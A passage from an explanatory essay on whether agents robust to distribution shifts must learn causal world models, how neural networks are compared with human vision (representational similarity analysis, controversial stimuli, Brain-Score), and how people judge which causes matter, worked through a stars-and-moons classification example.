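This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results, because it does not require using only causes as inputs. An agent with a causal model can use position while position is informative and ignore it after a shift that makes it useless.

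### Recovering a model from guesses

A case with two binary variables shows how the proof works. Each drawing is a star or a moon, and lies either in the "star corners" (top right and bottom left) or in the "moon corners". Half of the drawings are in the moon corners, and 70% of those are moons. In the star corners only 10% are moons, so moons make up 40% of all drawings. The agent guesses the category without seeing the drawing and scores 1 if it is right. (The 70% and 10% come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*.)

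Two illustrators could produce these figures in different ways. One picks a corner and then decides what to draw there, so the causal arrow runs from position to category. The other picks the category first, so the arrow runs from category to position. Their drawings have the same joint distribution of position and category, so we can't tell the two illustrators apart however many drawings we observe.

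Now someone makes the illustrator use the moon corners and tells the agent. If the illustrator picks the corner first, 70% of the new drawings are moons, and the agent should guess "moon". If the illustrator picks the category first, 60% are still stars, and the agent should guess "star". If an agent guesses well after such an announcement, we can therefore tell from its guess whether the corner affects the category or the category affects the corner.

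Mixed interventions give the exact probabilities:

1. Announce an intervention σ and note the agent's guess. It is right with some unknown probability p.
2. Choose a second intervention σ′ that makes this guess wrong, here by forcing the other category.
3. Announce that σ happens with probability q and σ′ with probability 1 − q. The original guess is now right with probability pq.
4. Vary q until the agent switches. It switches where pq = ½, so p = 1/(2q).

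| Intervention σ | Corner first: best guess | Corner first: switch at q | Category first: best guess | Category first: switch at q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Star (60%) | 5/6 | Star (60%) | 5/6 |
| Use the moon corners | Moon (70%) | 5/7 | Star (60%) | 5/6 |
| Use the star corners | Star (90%) | 5/9 | Star (60%) | 5/6 |

For the illustrator who picks the corner first, the last two rows give the effect of position on category. The first row then shows that half the drawings are in the moon corners, because 70% and 10% average to 40% only when weighted equally. We can therefore recover the whole model from the three switching points, although the agent never stated a probability.

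The general proof also works backwards from the utility, starting with the variables that affect it directly, then finding their causes, then the causes of those. At each step it fixes every variable off the path under study, leaving one unknown probability to solve for. To find a variable's direct causes, it changes the other variables one at a time and checks whether that probability changes. Where necessary, it also hides observations from the agent. Whoever runs the procedure must know the utility function and the list of variables.

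An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because near the switching point the worse guess adds only a small regret, |2pq − 1|. With a regret of up to 0.05 and a true p of 0.70, the estimate can fall between 0.67 and 0.74. This is precise enough to distinguish 70% from 10% but not from 72%, which is why weak arrows are missing from the recovered causal graph.

The LessWrong post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the proof for imperfect agents seems to need three unstated assumptions, but allows that they might follow from the stated ones. The first is that the policy isn't random. An agent that picked the worse guess 1% of the time would have a regret of at most 0.01, but it would never switch completely from one guess to the other. In the two-variable case, the proof can use the agent's more frequent guess instead, which at most doubles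 the tolerance around the switching point. The second assumption is that the regret bound holds for each observation separately. An agent with low average regret can still be badly wrong about rare observations. The third is that the agent's switching points are slightly shifted versions of the ideal ones, although errors within the regret bound could make the pattern much messier. This matters little with only two decisions, because the agent can waver only within a narrow band. These objections don't affect the theorem for optimal agents.

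Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision fell within the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure identified the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The simulation used no trained network, so it tests the method but does not show that existing systems meet its conditions.

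### Which conditions hold for the stars and moons

The theorem requires that the decision not affect anything in the environment that the utility depends on. This condition holds for the star and moon task, since naming a drawing doesn't alter it, and for standard classification generally. It fails for a robot that moves the objects it works with. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version without this condition in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and apply it to sequences of decisions. Their procedure in the shorter paper, which supplied the 70% and 10% figures, needs an exactly optimal agent and does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision affects directly.

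A more awkward condition of the theorem is that no single policy can be optimal under every distribution. Suppose that the label names the shape in the picture and that every shape is clear, as in the original experiment. Classifying by shape is then optimal wherever the drawings lie and however common stars are, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply. An agent can be robust on this task just by using shape, and Ceriscioli and Mohan say that in such cases it does not need to learn a causal model to be robust.

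The condition does hold if some drawings are smudged, as in the earlier two-cue example. The best policy there followed position in training, but shape once position no longer predicted the label. (It also holds if the label is the category that the experimenters had in mind, because an intervention could then put a moon's shape on a "star". Few people would want a classifier to be robust to that.)

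The agent must also know which shift has occurred, because in the theorem it has a separate policy π_σ for each shift. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and can adjust without first experimenting on the new patients. The star and moon network had no such information about its shift. Richens and Everitt answer that coping with an unannounced shift is harder, so it must require at least as much knowledge.

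That reasoning is sound, but the theorem still does not apply to ordinary classifiers. A trained classifier with fixed weights applies the same policy to every picture. If no single policy is optimal under every shift, such a classifier cannot keep its regret close to zero under all of them, whatever it has learned. The theorem can apply only to systems that adjust to a new setting, for example by reading a description of it or by training further on pictures from it.

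The theorem limits what systems that do adjust can learn from labelled drawings from one distribution. Such drawings are not enough to determine which illustrator made them, so they cannot guarantee good guesses after someone intervenes on position. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside transfer learning. Unlabelled drawings from the new setting may help. If the number of drawings in the star corners changes when stars become more or less common, that is evidence that category influences position.

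The last condition is that the shifts include every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, observed or not. Mixtures of interventions that fix all the variables can produce any joint distribution over them, so the agent must do nearly as well as possible under every such distribution. Real tests cover far fewer shifts. Beery and colleagues' camera traps covered 20 locations, and the coloured digits had three environments. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

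The theorem covers a large set of shifts, but it leaves out selection bias, a common source of spurious cues. Richens and Everitt note that selection bias is not naturally expressed as an intervention. Suppose that an illustrator makes 400 drawings, 100 for each combination of category and corner type, and an editor keeps only the 200 in which the two match. Corner type now predicts category perfectly, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. To represent this, the graph needs an extra variable for whether the editor kept a drawing, and the data include only the kept drawings. A mixture of interventions could imitate the result by producing only matching drawings, but that would misdescribe how the correlation arose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the shift that occurs when the editor starts keeping every drawing, even if the agent is told about it.

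### A classifier robust only to changes of position

Suppose that an agent guesses well under every intervention on position, but that nobody has tested it under any other. For the illustrator who picks the corner first, it guesses "moon" for the moon corners and "star" for the star corners. If someone mixes these two interventions, the agent switches when the probability of the moon corners is 2/3. With a and b for the shares of moons in the two kinds of corner, that gives one equation:

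(2/3)a + (1/3)b = 1/2

The true values, 0.7 and 0.1, satisfy it, but so do 0.6 and 0.3. Without interventions that force the category, the agent's guesses show that position matters but not how much.

If the agent guesses "star" for both kinds of corner, its guesses show even less about the effect of position. Moons could make up 40% of the drawings in both kinds of corner, in which case position has no effect, or 40% in one and 10% in the other, in which case it has a large effect. The best guess is "star" either way.

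A classifier that takes the drawing as input can be robust to changes in position without representing why position and category were correlated. Kayhan and van Gemert's network with circular padding did equally well after the heights changed, because its architecture kept it from using height. A network like this could still classify stars and moons by size instead of shape. Richens and Everitt asked whether robust agents need causal models or whether other inductive biases are enough. For a narrow set of shifts, such as changes in height, the right inductive bias is enough.

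### From new environments to new goals

Later theorems replace the set of shifts with a set of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in one fixed environment that it fully observes. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, and its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to recover P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state, with an error of at most

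√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on the agent switching its choice. The agent must choose between two goals. One is for a transition to happen at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the transition's probability, P. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51, and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

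Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. A classifier is much closer to such an agent than to one that plans, because its answer is immediately right or wrong.

An agent also needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals than to perform well under many shifts. It can plan perfectly if it knows the probability that each action will lead from one state of the world to the next. According to Richens and colleagues, these probabilities generally do not determine whether one variable causes another at the same moment. A good planner therefore might not know which illustrator it was dealing with.

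Two papers relax the assumptions about the agent. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to partly observed environments and, if δ is below ½, to agents that choose at random. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment, though the recovered model is less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of tests. He measures regret as a share of the best achievable success rate and treats each test as a bet on one of two outcomes.

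Nayebi's formula shows how much ignorance a given regret allows. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w has a regret of

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the odds are 70 to 30, a regret of 0.05 means that the agent picks the worse bet less than 9% of the time. When they are 51 to 49, an agent that always picks the worse bet has a regret of less than 0.04. To keep its regret low, an agent must therefore learn the differences that its tests reward, but it need not learn any others. The star and moon training set is an extreme case, because a network gained nothing on any of the pictures by telling shape from position.

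Nayebi also limits the kind of causal knowledge involved. Under his conditions, one can approximately recover the effects of the agent's interventions, meaning its actions. But even knowing those effects exactly is not generally enough to determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

These theorems all concern what an outsider can infer from an agent's choices. Richens and Everitt say that a robust policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and conclude from this that the agent has learned one. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would also be equivalent in this sense, even if no part of it resembled a graph. Richens and colleagues are more careful, saying that their own theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it to plan.

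*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing the inside of an agent, and it drops the assumption that the agent is told which shift has occurred. The agent has to infer this from its own experience, which it stores in memory. Suppose that two environments require different actions in the same state, and that good policies in both are likely to reach that state. Yamin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently good agent's memory in that state must then differ between the two environments. The memory need not differ if the environments call for the same actions. To decode from memory how each environment responds to actions, they must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict the value of additional goals designed to test those responses.

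## When a model predicts human vision but uses other features

The theorems about robust agents show what an agent must have learned, given its choices. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use trained image classifiers as models of human and primate vision. They can measure how well a network predicts people's answers or neural activity, but good predictions do not show that the network and the brain use the same features.

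The usual target for models of human vision is the ventral visual pathway, a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. It runs from V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, whose activity carries information about an object's category, position and size. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, point out that convolutional networks have a similar layout, with a series of layers that each apply much the same operation at every place in the image.

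### How researchers score a model of vision

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, lists three grounds for the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition: they are the most accurate models at classifying photographs, the best at predicting which images people get wrong, and the best at predicting brain activity.

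Matching human accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the same features as people. If two systems each classify 90% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Wichmann and Geirhos describe a stricter measure called error consistency, which compares the errors of people and networks image by image.

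*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) scores a network against brain activity, measured with brain scans in people and single-neuron recordings in macaques.

1. Give the network the same images that the people or monkeys looked at, and record the features in every other layer.
2. For each neuron, or each small volume of a brain scan, fit a linear formula that predicts its response from the network's features. Use nine tenths of the images.
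3. Predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the measurements. Repeat until every image has been in the held-out tenth.
4. Correct the correlation for noise in the measurements, since even a perfect model could not predict the noise.

The correction is reasonable, but it can make a small achievement look large. Bowers's group gives an example from language research, where networks predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences, but in three of the four datasets that variation was only 4% to 10% of the total.

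### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their parts. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Present the same images to both systems and record each one's pattern of activity for every image.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the patterns for every pair of images, for example as 1 minus their correlation. The resulting table of distances describes the system's representational geometry.
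3. Correlate the distances in one table with those in the other. This correlation is the RSA score.

The same method works with people's judgements of how similar two images are, as in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

The stars and moons example shows how a spurious cue can produce a high score. Suppose one system responds only to a drawing's shape, and another only to whether the drawing lies in the corners where stars appeared in training. For each system, the distance between two drawings is 0 if it responds to them in the same way and 1 if it doesn't. With two stars in star corners and two moons in moon corners, the two systems produce identical tables of distances, so the RSA score is 1. With one drawing of each combination of shape and corner instead, the tables differ and the score falls below 1.

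| Pair of drawings | Distance by shape | Distance by position |
|---|---|---|
| Star in star corner, star in moon corner | 0 | 1 |
| Star in star corner, moon in star corner | 1 | 0 |
| Star in star corner, moon in moon corner | 1 | 1 |
| Star in moon corner, moon in star corner | 1 | 1 |
| Star in moon corner, moon in moon corner | 1 | 0 |
| Moon in star corner, moon in moon corner | 0 | 1 |

The score falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed. Dujmović's group calls the misleading match a mimic effect and uses the term modulation effect for the way the score depends on the choice of images.

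Dujmović and colleagues demonstrate both effects by applying two known formulas to points on a plane. One formula measures the straight-line distance between two points, and the other measures the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one dataset, the points cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units and 76° apart. Both formulas separate the clusters, so their tables correlate strongly. In the other dataset, the points cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation is low.

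### Networks that relied on a single pixel

The researchers then tested whether this could happen with real networks and real brains. They added a small mark to every image in a dataset, in a place that depended on the image's category, and trained networks on the marked images. They compared these networks with three reference systems.

| Reference system | Images | Mark | Where the mark went |
|---|---|---|---|
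| A normally trained network | Small photographs, 10 categories | One pixel | Distances between marks followed the network's own geometry |
| IT cortex of two macaques | 3,200 images, 8 categories | 5×5 pixels | Distances followed the geometry of the macaques' brain activity |
| Human IT cortex | 910 images, 6 categories | One pixel | Animate categories near each other, and faces closer together than bodies |

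The trained networks relied almost entirely on the marks. They classified the images nearly perfectly with the marks and at about chance without them. Yet in all three comparisons their RSA scores matched those of normally trained networks. When the researchers put the marks in places unrelated to the reference geometry, the scores were much lower. The monkeys and people had viewed the images without marks, so their brains could not have used the same cue.

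The macaque result is less surprising than it sounds because eight categories have only 28 distances between them, and the researchers searched for an arrangement of marks that fitted those distances. However, they got similar results when they compared all 3,200 images individually. The human result is stronger evidence because the marks followed only the grouping of the categories. Any cue, such as colour or texture, that is more similar among animals than between animals and objects could raise the score in the same way.

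Dujmović's group calls the error of inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score "not just possible but also probable". The experiments show that the error is possible and make it plausible, but they do not show how often it happens. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether such cues explain the scores in earlier studies.

One reply is to define a representation as a pattern of similarities between images, so that two systems with the same pattern represent the images in the same way. Two systems' patterns can match on one set of images and differ on another, so anyone who uses this definition must still specify the set. The definition also leaves out what many vision scientists want to know, such as whether the brain recognises an object by its shape or by how its surface reflects light.

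RSA can also give a low score to systems that perform the same task. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs allow many equally good codes with different geometries. A network can drift among these codes during ordinary training, so its table of distances keeps changing. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

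*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes simplified networks mathematically and finds that RSA reliably reflects a shared function only where constraints allow the network a single geometry. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers more support for comparing networks with brains, arguing that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly. But it also finds that this alignment doesn't guarantee a high RSA score. RSA and linear prediction were positively related once the researchers removed the parts of the features that were irrelevant to the task.

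### The dispute over controlled experiments

Bowers's group argues that the practice of ranking models by how well they predict needs to change. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in different ways. To find out how a system works, the group says, researchers should manipulate one factor at a time and check whether the model responds as people do. They should also prefer severe tests, which a model is very likely to fail if it is wrong in the relevant respect.

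Bowers and colleagues mainly criticise Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines tests of behaviour and brain activity. One of its datasets contains thousands of images in which researchers varied the size, position and orientation of objects, but Brain-Score averages over these changes and gives each network one number. It also averages over 17 manipulations from a behavioural study, including one that replaced photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape. This averaging removes the information about which features a network uses. Bowers and colleagues reviewed controlled experiments instead and concluded that current networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

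*Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues) is the group's reply to the many published commentaries on the article. Several critics took the article as a call to abandon deep networks. The group replies that it did not recommend this, and that the first of its four proposed research programmes was to keep modifying standard networks until they reproduce the key experiments.

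A more substantial disagreement is over whether a model of vision must be able to process photographs. Several critics consider this a minimum requirement. Love and Mok, for example, object to returning to toy models that work only on toy problems. The reply to these critics is that a model's purpose is to explain, and the example given is JIM. This older network recognises only simple line drawings, but unlike current networks it reproduces people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together.

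Critics also defended the benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues argue that controlled experiments answer specific questions but depend on the theories behind them, while large sets of natural images test many models under realistic conditions. They want models that succeed at both kinds of test. Bowers and colleagues respond that uncontrolled studies also have hidden assumptions, and that few of the commentaries addressed the problem of confounds.

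They are right about that problem, because predicting responses to one set of images, however accurately, cannot rule out a cue that runs through the whole set. But a controlled experiment can test only a factor that someone has thought to vary, and a benchmark may reveal a failure that nobody expected. The two sides are also closer in practice than the exchange suggests. Brain-Score's developers announced that they would add a controlled experiment on how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, and Bowers's group is building MindSet, a collection of such experiments for testing networks. The group also concedes that networks have had some successes. For example, networks trained without labels reproduce some human illusions about how glossy a surface is.

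### What a good model should do

Cao and Yamins also require more than prediction from an explanatory model, but they think some deep networks can provide it. They say such a model must describe the causal relations in its target and be intelligible, so that a person can reason with it. They start from an existing requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations. Theorists call an exact version of this correspondence causal abstraction. Cao and Yamins then add two conditions.

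One condition is that the model must produce the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A diagram with a single box for each brain area fails this condition because it can't take a picture as input and produce an answer.

The other condition concerns how to match a model to a brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers already need a way to predict a neuron in one animal from the neurons of another. For higher visual areas, they usually assume that a weighted sum is enough:

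response of neuron i in animal T = a₁ · (neuron 1 in animal S) + … + a_M · (neuron M in animal S)

Cao and Yamins propose that a model should predict an animal's neural responses about as well as another animal's responses do, using the same kind of formula. This excludes some models that behave correctly. A network with one enormous layer can in principle imitate a deep network's answers, but its units would not map onto successive brain areas by weighted sums. Cao and Yamins admit that nobody has collected enough data to confirm that weighted sums are the right formula, and that this formula is probably too permissive. For instance, it does not preserve the share of neurons that respond mainly to faces. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) takes up the proposal.

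The networks that relied on added marks would fail the requirement to run, because they could not classify unmarked images. A network that uses a cue found in ordinary photographs is harder to exclude, because testing it on new photographs from the same source is only an i.i.d. test. A weighted sum that predicts a neuron's response is a correlation, not evidence that the causal relations match. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

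Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish statistical models, which need only give the right output for each input, from mechanistic models, which describe how causes inside the system produce the output. They object to judging models on a single scale, since a model can be excellent for prediction and poor for explanation, and which matters more depends on the purpose. They consider deep networks valuable tools and "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. They also accept that a behaviour as complex as object recognition may have no simple model, in which case models of it will unavoidably be harder to understand.

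### Images on which models disagree

A star in a moon's corner distinguishes a classifier that goes by shape from one that goes by position. When nobody knows which cues two networks use, a computer can search for images that separate them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, start with random noise and adjust the pixels until model A detects one category, a, and model B detects another, b. They maximise the score

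c = min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability that A assigns to category a. Suppose that A gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.10 to "3", while B gives 0.80 to "3" and 0.15 to "7". The four terms are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so c is 0.80, above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. However people classify the image, at least one of the models has to be wrong about them.

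| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images | 720 | 420 in each of two batches |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| Observers | 30 | 30 for each batch |
| Best match to people overall | A generative model | A partly generative model |
| Better match on ordinary images | Discriminative networks | A discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet |

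Many images that discriminative networks confidently classified as digits were unrecognizable to people. The generative models' success fits earlier evidence that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. Their advantage is less clear for photographs. On the controversial photographs alone, the partly generative model was not significantly better than networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a classifier. In both experiments, the other observers' average answer predicted a person's answers better than any model did.

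The models' ranking depended on the images. Wichmann and Geirhos's view allows for this, but a single benchmark score would not show it. The result also supports Bowers's group on one point, since the models that ranked highest on ordinary images were not the best at predicting how people respond to unfamiliar images.

A similar test in November 2026 had a more negative result. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four networks that resist adversarial examples, using 1,008 images with recognisable object-like forms. On average, the networks assigned a probability of 0.99 to the categories they were meant to detect, but none of the four agreed with people significantly more or less often than chance. When the choice is between two categories, every human answer that favours one network counts against its rival, so the average agreement must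 be about 50%. The individual scores are still informative, because a network that classified these images as people do would have been well above 50%.

Comparing every pair of models takes many images. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) instead finds the two distortions of an image that best separate a set of models of any size. If each round of human testing eliminates half the models, 64 models require about 12 distortions, compared with 128 for an earlier method that needed two per model.

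### Intervening on the model and the brain

Controversial images test behaviour, but researchers can also test whether a network and a brain work alike internally by intervening on one and checking what the other predicts. Grujičić and Illari examine two such studies in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*.

In one of them, Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a network to design artificial images for macaques. Some images drove a chosen site in V4 beyond the strongest response it had given to natural images. Others were meant to activate one site while keeping activity at the others low. The network also predicted the responses to these unfamiliar images, which is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses a model to guide electrical stimulation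 of the brain itself.

In the other study, Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a linear transformation of the brain activity produced by the same image. The network still classified images better than chance, which they took as evidence that the representations were similar. But its accuracy fell from about 80% to less than 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to less than 2% in another. Bowers's group adds that even high accuracy would not rule out a confound, because the transformation might turn the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture.

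Grujičić and Illari conclude that these studies have improved prediction and control but have not yet explained how the brain recognises objects. The two methods produced conflicting results about which part of the system performs which operation. Grujičić and Illari's conclusion is fair, particularly about Bashivan's result, because people can learn to control a device without knowing how it works.

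In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used one layer of AlexNet to predict the average activity of one volunteer's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. They fitted two linear formulas, one that allowed positive and negative weights on the units, and another that allowed only positive weights and favoured a small number of units. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well, so prediction accuracy alone could not decide between them.

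For each formula, the researchers then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149. With the positive formula, the worst affected categories included trombones and balance beams, whose photographs often contain faces. With the other formula, the worst affected included container ships and poles.

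The positive formula seems more plausible, because damage to the real face area impairs face recognition. But Prince and colleagues intervened only on the network, so the comparison does not show which formula is right about the volunteer's brain. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the face area itself and compare the resulting errors with the two predictions, and such experiments are expensive and difficult.

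## How "causally closer to the label" might be made exact

Interventions on a network or a brain show which features it uses. When people call a star's shape causally closer to the label than its position in the frame, they are judging which features a classifier should use. Psychologists have studied the related question of why people single out one of the many causes of an event.

### Which causes people prefer

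*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of the psychology, mentions a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. Its causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. Asked why the accident happened, people would select only one or two, and they tend to prefer events close to the outcome. But they readily make exceptions. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), they trace the chain back past the nearer events if a more distant one was a human action or something abnormal. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) adds another exception, for early events that determine the course of what follows.

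Normality has a stronger and stranger effect. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, use a game in which a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. One ball in ten is green in the first box, and four in ten are blue in the second. Alice draws a green ball and a blue ball, and wins because the rules require both. Was it the green ball or the blue one that made her win? On their account, people imagine other ways the round could have gone, staying fairly close to what happened. The probability of imagining that a variable X has the value x is

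s · δ(x) + (1 − s) · P(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if X really had that value and 0 if not, P(x) is its ordinary probability, and s sets how closely people stick to the facts. With s = 0.5, people imagine a green ball 55% of the time and a blue one 70% of the time. They then judge each ball by how strongly it correlates with winning across these imagined rounds.

| Rule of the game | Green ball (rare) | Blue ball (common) |
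|---|---|---|
| The player needs both | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Either is enough | 0.44 | 0.60 |

People's judgements show the same reversal. They favour the rarer cause when both causes are needed for an outcome, and the more common one when either is enough. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives this pattern from a different idea, that a speaker names the cause most useful to a listener who wants to control the outcome.

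Quillien and Lucas's model fitted the average judgements well in nine earlier studies, one of which asked how far each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused his victory. An older model fitted them well too. It scores a cause C of an effect E as a weighted average:

(1 − SP) · necessity + SP · sufficiency

SP is the probability of imagining that C happened. Necessity is 1 if removing C would have prevented E, and sufficiency is the probability that adding C would bring about E in a situation that had neither. Quillien and Lucas had to run new experiments with more complicated games to tell the two models apart, and the results favoured their own model.

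A preference for nearby causes can follow from such a model without any rule about distance. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, gives the example of cooking bacon, which sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours. If each link works about two thirds of the time, the model gives the detector a score of 0.59 and the bacon 0.33, because the correlation weakens at every unreliable link. The researchers taught 47 students a small network of hormones in mice, with both near and distant causes. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average judgements of responsibility, but at 0.73 with those of a typical individual. When all the hormones were present, the students gave the distant cause more credit than the model did.

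The finding most directly relevant to shape and position is about stability. In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) told participants about an experiment on whether eating yona plants gave zelmos, invented lizard-like animals, sore antennas. They measured the strength of the effect by ΔP, the share of yona-eaters with sore antennas minus the share among the rest. By accident, half of the zelmos in the story had drunk salty water and half had drunk fresh water.

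| Version of the story | ΔP, salty water | ΔP, fresh water | Average ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Unstable | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Participants were more willing to agree that yonas cause sore antennas in the stable version, although the average effect was no stronger there.

Most of this research doesn't apply directly to the stars and moons, because it is about which of several causes deserves credit for one effect. In the original experiment, shape and position are both effects of one cause, the category. Vasilyeva and colleagues' result applies better because it is about how readily people accept a causal generalisation. "Being a star gives a drawing five points" holds almost everywhere, while "being a star puts a drawing in the top right" holds in one laboratory. This difference may well explain the intuition, though none of these experiments tested it on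 pictures.

People's causal judgements also depend on what would have happened otherwise, whereas a training set records only what did happen. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg et al. showed participants pairs of physical situations in which the same thing happened but different things would have happened otherwise, and the participants' causal judgements differed dramatically.

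### Counting steps

The most literal definition of causal closeness is the number of arrows between a feature and the label. Whether this favours shape depends on where the labels come from.

| How the drawings get their labels | Arrows between shape and label | Arrows between position and label |
|---|---|---|
| A program picks the category, then draws the shape and places it | 1 | 1 |
| An illustrator picks a corner, then a category to suit it, then draws the shape | 1 | 1 |
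| A person looks at each finished drawing and labels it by its shape | 1 | No causal path from position to label |

The program and the illustrator both produce a tie. In the illustrator's case, position is a cause of the category and shape is an effect of it, so breaking the tie by preferring causes would select position. Only the case of the person who labels by shape gives the intuitive answer, and we can't tell from the training set which row applies.

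Even the tie depends on how finely we describe the program. Suppose the program looks up a list of ten points for a star, joins them with lines and fills in the outline, but needs only one random choice to place the drawing. If we count each operation as a variable, position is closer to the category than shape is. If we then describe the placement in more detail, the order changes back. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that causal claims are relative to a model, so it is important to justify the choice of variables. Step counts are an extreme case, because adding an intermediate variable changes the count without changing anything about the world.

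Counting causal steps works less well for cows than for stars. A cow's outline results from genes and years of growth, while the grass is in the photograph because a farmer opened a gate. If we count steps from the animal's species, the grass could easily come out closer than the outline.

### Stability and proportionality

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed ways to rank causal relationships. Two of them, which he applies to biological examples in *Causation in biology* (2010), could in principle break the tie between shape and position.

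A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. The earlier example of two imperfect cues, in which position was right in 98% of the training pictures and shape in 95%, illustrates this numerically. ΔP is the share of stars that have the star's version of a cue minus the share of moons that have it.

| Background conditions | ΔP for position | ΔP for shape |
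|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Corners chosen at random | 0 | 0.90 |
| Corners mostly swapped (10% match) | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| Corners as in training, heavy smudging (shape right in 60%) | 0.96 | 0.20 |

In the training conditions alone, position has the stronger relationship with the label. Across the first three rows, only shape is perfectly stable, which matches the intuition. Similarly, a cow keeps its outline when it moves from grass to a beach.

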